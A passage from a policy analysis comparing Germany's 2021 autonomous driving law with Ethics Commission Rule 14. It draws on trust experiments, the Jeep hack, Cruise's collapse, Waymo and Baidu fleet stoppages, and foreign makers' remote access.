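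The government promised to consider the Bundesrat's proposal, but thought it unfair to make keepers insure against events far outside their control. It said that makers were responsible for protecting vehicles against hackers, and that a keeper might still be liable if they failed to install a protection the maker had supplied. The government thus explained who should prevent an attack, but not who pays the passengers if the maker and the keeper have both done their duty. The committee did not adopt the proposal.

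### What has no counterpart in the Act

The Act covers most of the dangers in Rule 14, but less of the limit that the commission placed on them.

| Element of Rule 14 | Closest provisions | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of the IT system | Section 1e(2) no. 10; section 1f(3) nos. 1, 3 and 6 | The duties concern protection and response, whatever the scale of the harm |
| All conceivable attacks | Section 1f(3) nos. 1 and 2 | The risk assessment covers the dangers that the maker identifies |
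| Innate system weaknesses | Section 1e(2) nos. 6 and 7 | The vehicle has to recognise the fault or limit |
| Justifiable "only to the extent" | Approved operating areas, section 1e(1) no. 3 | The limit concerns places, not the number of vehicles one attack can reach |
| Lasting damage to public trust in road transport | None | The Act has no such threshold |

In the Bundestag paper, the government wrote about customers' trust in a new product, not trust in road transport as a whole. It wanted the maker's declaration to appear in the operating manual because this would help society accept autonomous vehicles and give users proof of safety that inspires trust.

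The Bundesrat came somewhat closer when it argued that people would accept the technology only if accident victims could rely on compensation. Hessel also called for protection against cyberattacks, partly for the sake of public acceptance. Neither proposed restricting automated driving if an attack could destroy public trust.

There is a good argument for leaving the threshold out of the Act, because the KBA needs criteria that it can check and defend in court, and a maker should know in advance what it has to prove. A radio link that is open to intruders is a much better ground for withdrawing an approval than a possible loss of public confidence. But the Act also does not limit how many vehicles may depend on the same system, although the KBA could check that number.

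As a result, no authority clearly has to consider the combined risk. The KBA examines the vehicle, while other authorities, mostly those of the federal states, approve the operating areas. A local authority can reasonably approve ten shuttles for its own town without considering whether the same attack could stop a thousand elsewhere. The Bundesrat wanted the KBA to approve the operating areas too, which would have given one authority an overview. Its reasons were expertise and consistency, and it did not mention attacks on whole fleets. The government replied that the constitution generally leaves it to the states to carry out federal laws, and that local authorities could judge traffic conditions better.

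The Act also makes exceptions that Rule 14 does not. Section 1k allows vehicles of the armed forces, police, intelligence services, fire brigades and some other public bodies to depart from the technical requirements, but only as far as their official purpose makes it strictly necessary and with due regard for public safety. An ambulance service may have good reasons for a special design, but a successful attack on its vehicles could damage public confidence more than an attack on a delivery van.

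Section 1l requires the transport ministry to evaluate the new provisions after the end of 2023, in particular their effects on the development of autonomous driving, data protection and the results of trials. Attacks and public trust are not on the list, although it is not exhaustive. Hessel doubted that the evaluation was broad enough and thought it made little sense without an overall plan. If necessary, the ministry is to repeat the evaluation by 2030, and it could examine either subject then.

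## Whether attacks and breakdowns destroy public trust

Rule 14 is based on the assumption that some attacks or failures would do lasting damage to people's confidence in road transport. The evidence supports a weaker claim. People quickly lose trust in a self-driving car when they learn that someone has hacked it, and one badly handled crash helped put a robotaxi company out of business. But robotaxi services have kept expanding after breakdowns that stopped many cars at once. Researchers have rarely measured confidence in road transport itself.

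### Experiments with hacked cars

*Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles* (Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed evidence, from three experiments in the UK and Japan. In the first, 163 people in the UK read a review of a self-driving car called Vehicle X and watched an animation of the car following and then overtaking a bus. At the end the dashboard malfunctioned and an alarm sounded. The researchers explained that this was a cyberattack and described the company's response, which was good in half the cases and bad in the rest.

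Average trust in Vehicle X fell from 80 to 34 on a scale of 0 to 100, and trust in the company fell from 70 to 33. Both effects are very large (Cohen's d of 1.99 and 1.51, where psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large). The study had no comparison group because every participant saw the attack, but ratings taken after each stage of the journey were lowest after the attack.

Trust in Vehicle X fell so far partly because it started high. Before they read about Vehicle X, the same people had rated their trust in self-driving cars in general at 37. The review raised trust in Vehicle X far above that level, and the attack lowered it to roughly the same level.

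Trust in self-driving cars in general rose slightly during the experiment, from 37 to 41, although people's stated likelihood of using one fell from 50 to 43. The car's star rating for cyber security, which ranged from 0.8 to 4.8, made no significant difference to trust after the attack, but the company's response made a clear difference. Averaging the published group results gives a final trust in Vehicle X of about 44 after a good response and 25 after a bad one. For self-driving cars in general, the figures are 47 and 35. This makes Rule 14 harder to apply, because the same attack can do more or less damage to trust depending on what the company does next.

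Phil Morgan, one of the researchers, went further, concluding that most of the people tested would never get into a self-driving car again after a hack, according to UNSW's announcement of a talk by him, *One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles* (2025). The first experiment does not support this, since an average likelihood of use of 43 is hard to reconcile with a majority who would never ride again. Morgan was more cautious when quoted in the announcement, saying he expected "a lot of people" to stay away.

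*Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that did include an undisturbed ride for comparison. Fifty people took simulated robotaxi trips along a five-mile city route. A passive attack reduced their trust, while an active one made the trip feel riskier and less safe.

Neither experiment followed people for long enough to show lasting damage to trust. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues cite a 2024 simulator experiment by Lim and colleagues in which trust recovered only partly after an attack, even though the car was driving faultlessly again. This suggests that trust recovers more slowly than the car's performance, but a simulator session cannot show whether people still trust the car less a year later.

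*Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (2026) gives the only recovery times in days, which come from a mathematical model where travellers receive false route advice during an attack. In one scenario, traffic returned to normal as soon as the attack ended, but trust took about 77 days to recover. A weaker attack did not reduce trust. Recovery time depends heavily on how much faster the modelled travellers lose trust than regain it. In another scenario, raising the ratio of the two rates from 1 to 15 lengthened recovery from 38 to 88 days. Faster loss of trust also reduced the damage to traffic, presumably because travellers stopped following the false advice sooner. Some distrust is therefore useful during an attack, although Rule 14 treats lost trust purely as a harm.

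### Trust in the car and trust in the road

These experiments are about people who ride in self-driving cars or might. *What if passengers experienced cyberattacks* (Ferriès, Payre and colleagues, 2025) also takes the passenger's point of view, studying how safe 420 people felt in scenarios involving attacks on driverless shuttles. Rule 14, however, also concerns people who will never ride in a self-driving vehicle.

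In the Cardiff study, trust in the hacked car and its company fell by more than half, while trust in self-driving cars in general did not fall. This suggests that distrust hardly spreads from one self-driving car to others, and it seems even less likely to spread to road traffic as a whole. But the participants had only watched one car's dashboard fail on a screen, and an attack that sent hundreds of cars into pedestrians might well have a different effect. To find out, researchers would have to ask cyclists, pedestrians and ordinary drivers how safe they felt before and after a serious incident, and check whether they travelled less.

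Many people also seem to give hacking little thought until it happens. Participants in the first Cardiff experiment ranked cyber security last among ten desirable features of a car, partly because some did not know what "cyber" meant. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Khan and colleagues of 2,062 people in Australia, New Zealand, the United States and the UK. Respondents who knew more about self-driving cars and cyber security saw security problems as a more important barrier to the technology. Current trust may therefore be a poor predictor of trust after a first serious attack.

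In an interview with 林 (2026) for *無人計程車最大風險是駭客*, Kara Kockelman, a transport engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, called hacking the biggest risk of robotaxis, but she still considered automated cars generally safer than human drivers. She expected people to get used to them as they had got used to lifts without attendants, a comparison the Ethics Commission also made in 2017.

### The Jeep recall and the end of Cruise

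In July 2015 two security researchers remotely interfered with a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist who had agreed to the test drove it on a public highway. No one was harmed. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles in the United States that shared the weakness, yet Jeep's American sales still reached a record that year. Sales are a rough measure of trust, and cheap petrol helped, but they provide no evidence that the demonstration put buyers off for long. The Cherokee was an ordinary car with a driver who could have noticed trouble, so the case is weak evidence of how people would react to an attack on an empty robotaxi.

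Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, fared much worse after a crash that involved no attacker. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is normally a sensible way to reach what German law calls the minimal-risk condition, but here it worsened her injuries.

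Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It judged the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. They disputed whether Cruise had shown officials the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

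Americans did not become more afraid of self-driving cars when the company collapsed. The motoring organisation AAA asks drivers every year whether they would be afraid to ride in one. The share who said yes was 68% in early 2023, before the crash, 66% in early 2024 and 61% in early 2025. The biggest recent change was a rise from 55% to 68% in the year before the crash. These national figures might hide a stronger reaction in San Francisco, but they fit Grunwald's expectation that a scandal would hurt the brand more than the technology.

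### Robotaxi fleets that stopped

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights in much of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Waymo resumed service the next day. A German technical supervisor overseeing 20 shuttles could fall behind in the same way.

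A failure in Wuhan, China, had longer-lasting consequences. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in live traffic, some of them on elevated roads, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. Police reported no injuries. 凤凰网's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published a hundred days later, describes several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours because neither the emergency button nor the on-board telephone brought effective help. It attributes the stoppage to a loss of contact with the company's cloud servers, which led each car to follow its minimal-risk strategy and stop where it was.

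Baidu suspended the whole Wuhan service the next day. China authorised robotaxis again in July, after a suspension of several months, as San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. In early August passengers could again book Apollo Go cars in some outer districts of Wuhan, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Some waited a long time without getting a car, and the busy central districts remained closed. By early September Baidu had still not published the exact cause.

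The Wuhan case shows a weakness in Germany's rule that a driverless vehicle must stop in the safest place possible when it loses its radio link. Stopping is sensible for one shuttle, but if a central failure cuts off a hundred at once, stopping them all causes the breakdown. A Chinese draft standard completed in June 2026 goes further by requiring, according to 凤凰网's commentary, that the onboard system handle the situation by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

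Waymo has had a series of smaller problems. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because some drove past closed ramps into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Over the Fourth of July holiday, some of its cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, and another caught fire after driving over a lit firework (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November it paused its San Francisco service again because cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

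Robotaxi companies have kept expanding despite these attacks and breakdowns. Waymo was putting driverless cars into 15 American cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). According to Gil (2026), in *Uber’s Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area*, Uber, Nuro and Lucid announced six days after Campbell's report on the floods that they had begun testing without safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area and planned a commercial launch for early 2027. This shows that companies and regulators are still willing to continue, and presumably that enough customers are too. It is much weaker evidence of trust among people who had no say in the expansion, such as those stuck behind a stationary robotaxi.

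These stoppages are also weak evidence of how attacks would affect trust. An attacker could choose the worst moment, keep the cars from restarting or make them move when they should stand still. People may also forgive a company more readily for being unprepared for a flood than for letting a stranger take control of its cars.

### The EU expert group's recommendations

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), the report of an expert group appointed by the European Commission, makes 20 recommendations. Unlike the German rule, none of them sets a threshold based on trust or mentions attacks or IT security. The closest is the second, under which designers should allow for deliberate or inadvertent misuse, but only by a vehicle's users. The group described its recommendations as incomplete, so the omission does not mean that it considered hacking harmless.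 Binding security requirements came from elsewhere, chiefly UN Regulation 155.

Trust still matters in this approach, but as a result of good conduct. *Operationalising the Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Fossa, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2022) treats the recommendations as a way to align the technology with fundamental EU values and so create "justified social trust". The word "justified" adds a condition missing from Rule 14. However, the recommendations contain no instruction for regulators to hold back a fleet that meets every other requirement but could fail all at once.

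The expert group was more helpful on what should happen after a failure, calling for a duty to explain what went wrong and for systems that are not too complex or opaque to explain. The Cardiff experiment suggests that a company's response affects trust, and the dispute over disclosure contributed to Cruise's downfall. But Baidu returned to the streets of Wuhan without publishing the exact cause of its failure, so authorities that want an explanation may have to require one before allowing a restart.

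### Foreign makers and remote access

The debate about foreign-made vehicles concerns access that the maker already has. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company in Oslo, tested a bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and found that Yutong could access it remotely for software updates and diagnostics, and could in theory stop it. Ruter did not find that Yutong had misused this access. Removing the connection would create a different danger, because makers, both foreign and domestic, use remote updates to fix security flaws quickly.

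In January 2025, the United States adopted a rule banning certain connected-car software with links to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed revising the EU Cybersecurity Act to allow restrictions on high-risk suppliers in critical sectors, including connected and automated vehicles. German law already lets the interior ministry prohibit the use of critical components from untrustworthy manufacturers in critical infrastructure, but lawmakers designed that power mainly for mobile phone networks.

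The question is becoming more practical for driverless fleets. Baidu began testing Apollo Go in London with Uber and Lyft-owned Freenow in July 2026, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026). It had started road tests with the Swiss company PostBus in June, according to FintecDaily.

The German Act of 2021 is not well suited to this danger. A maker acting under pressure from its government would be using authorised access, so the vehicle might detect nothing unusual and keep driving. The maker's duty to report manipulation is of little use if the maker is responsible for it. Rule 14 covers the case more easily because it depends on how much harm a conceivable attack could do, whoever carries it out. The same reasoning applies if an attacker gains control of a German maker's update system.

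### Flaws found with AI

AI tools now help both attackers and defenders find flaws in software, which shortens the time before a conceivable attack becomes a practical one. They do not widen the range of conceivable attacks, because Rule 14 already covers attacks that nobody has worked out yet. A maker that uses the same tools may find and repair a flaw first, but an old car that no longer receives updates stays vulnerable.

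Faster discovery of flaws could also make outages more common if cars have to wait for each critical update before driving themselves, as the Ethics Commission suggested. If every critical update keeps a fleet off the road for two days (an invented figure), the fleet loses four days of service a year with two updates and 24 with one a month. The time a maker needs to update its whole fleet therefore matters at least as much as the number of flaws it finds.
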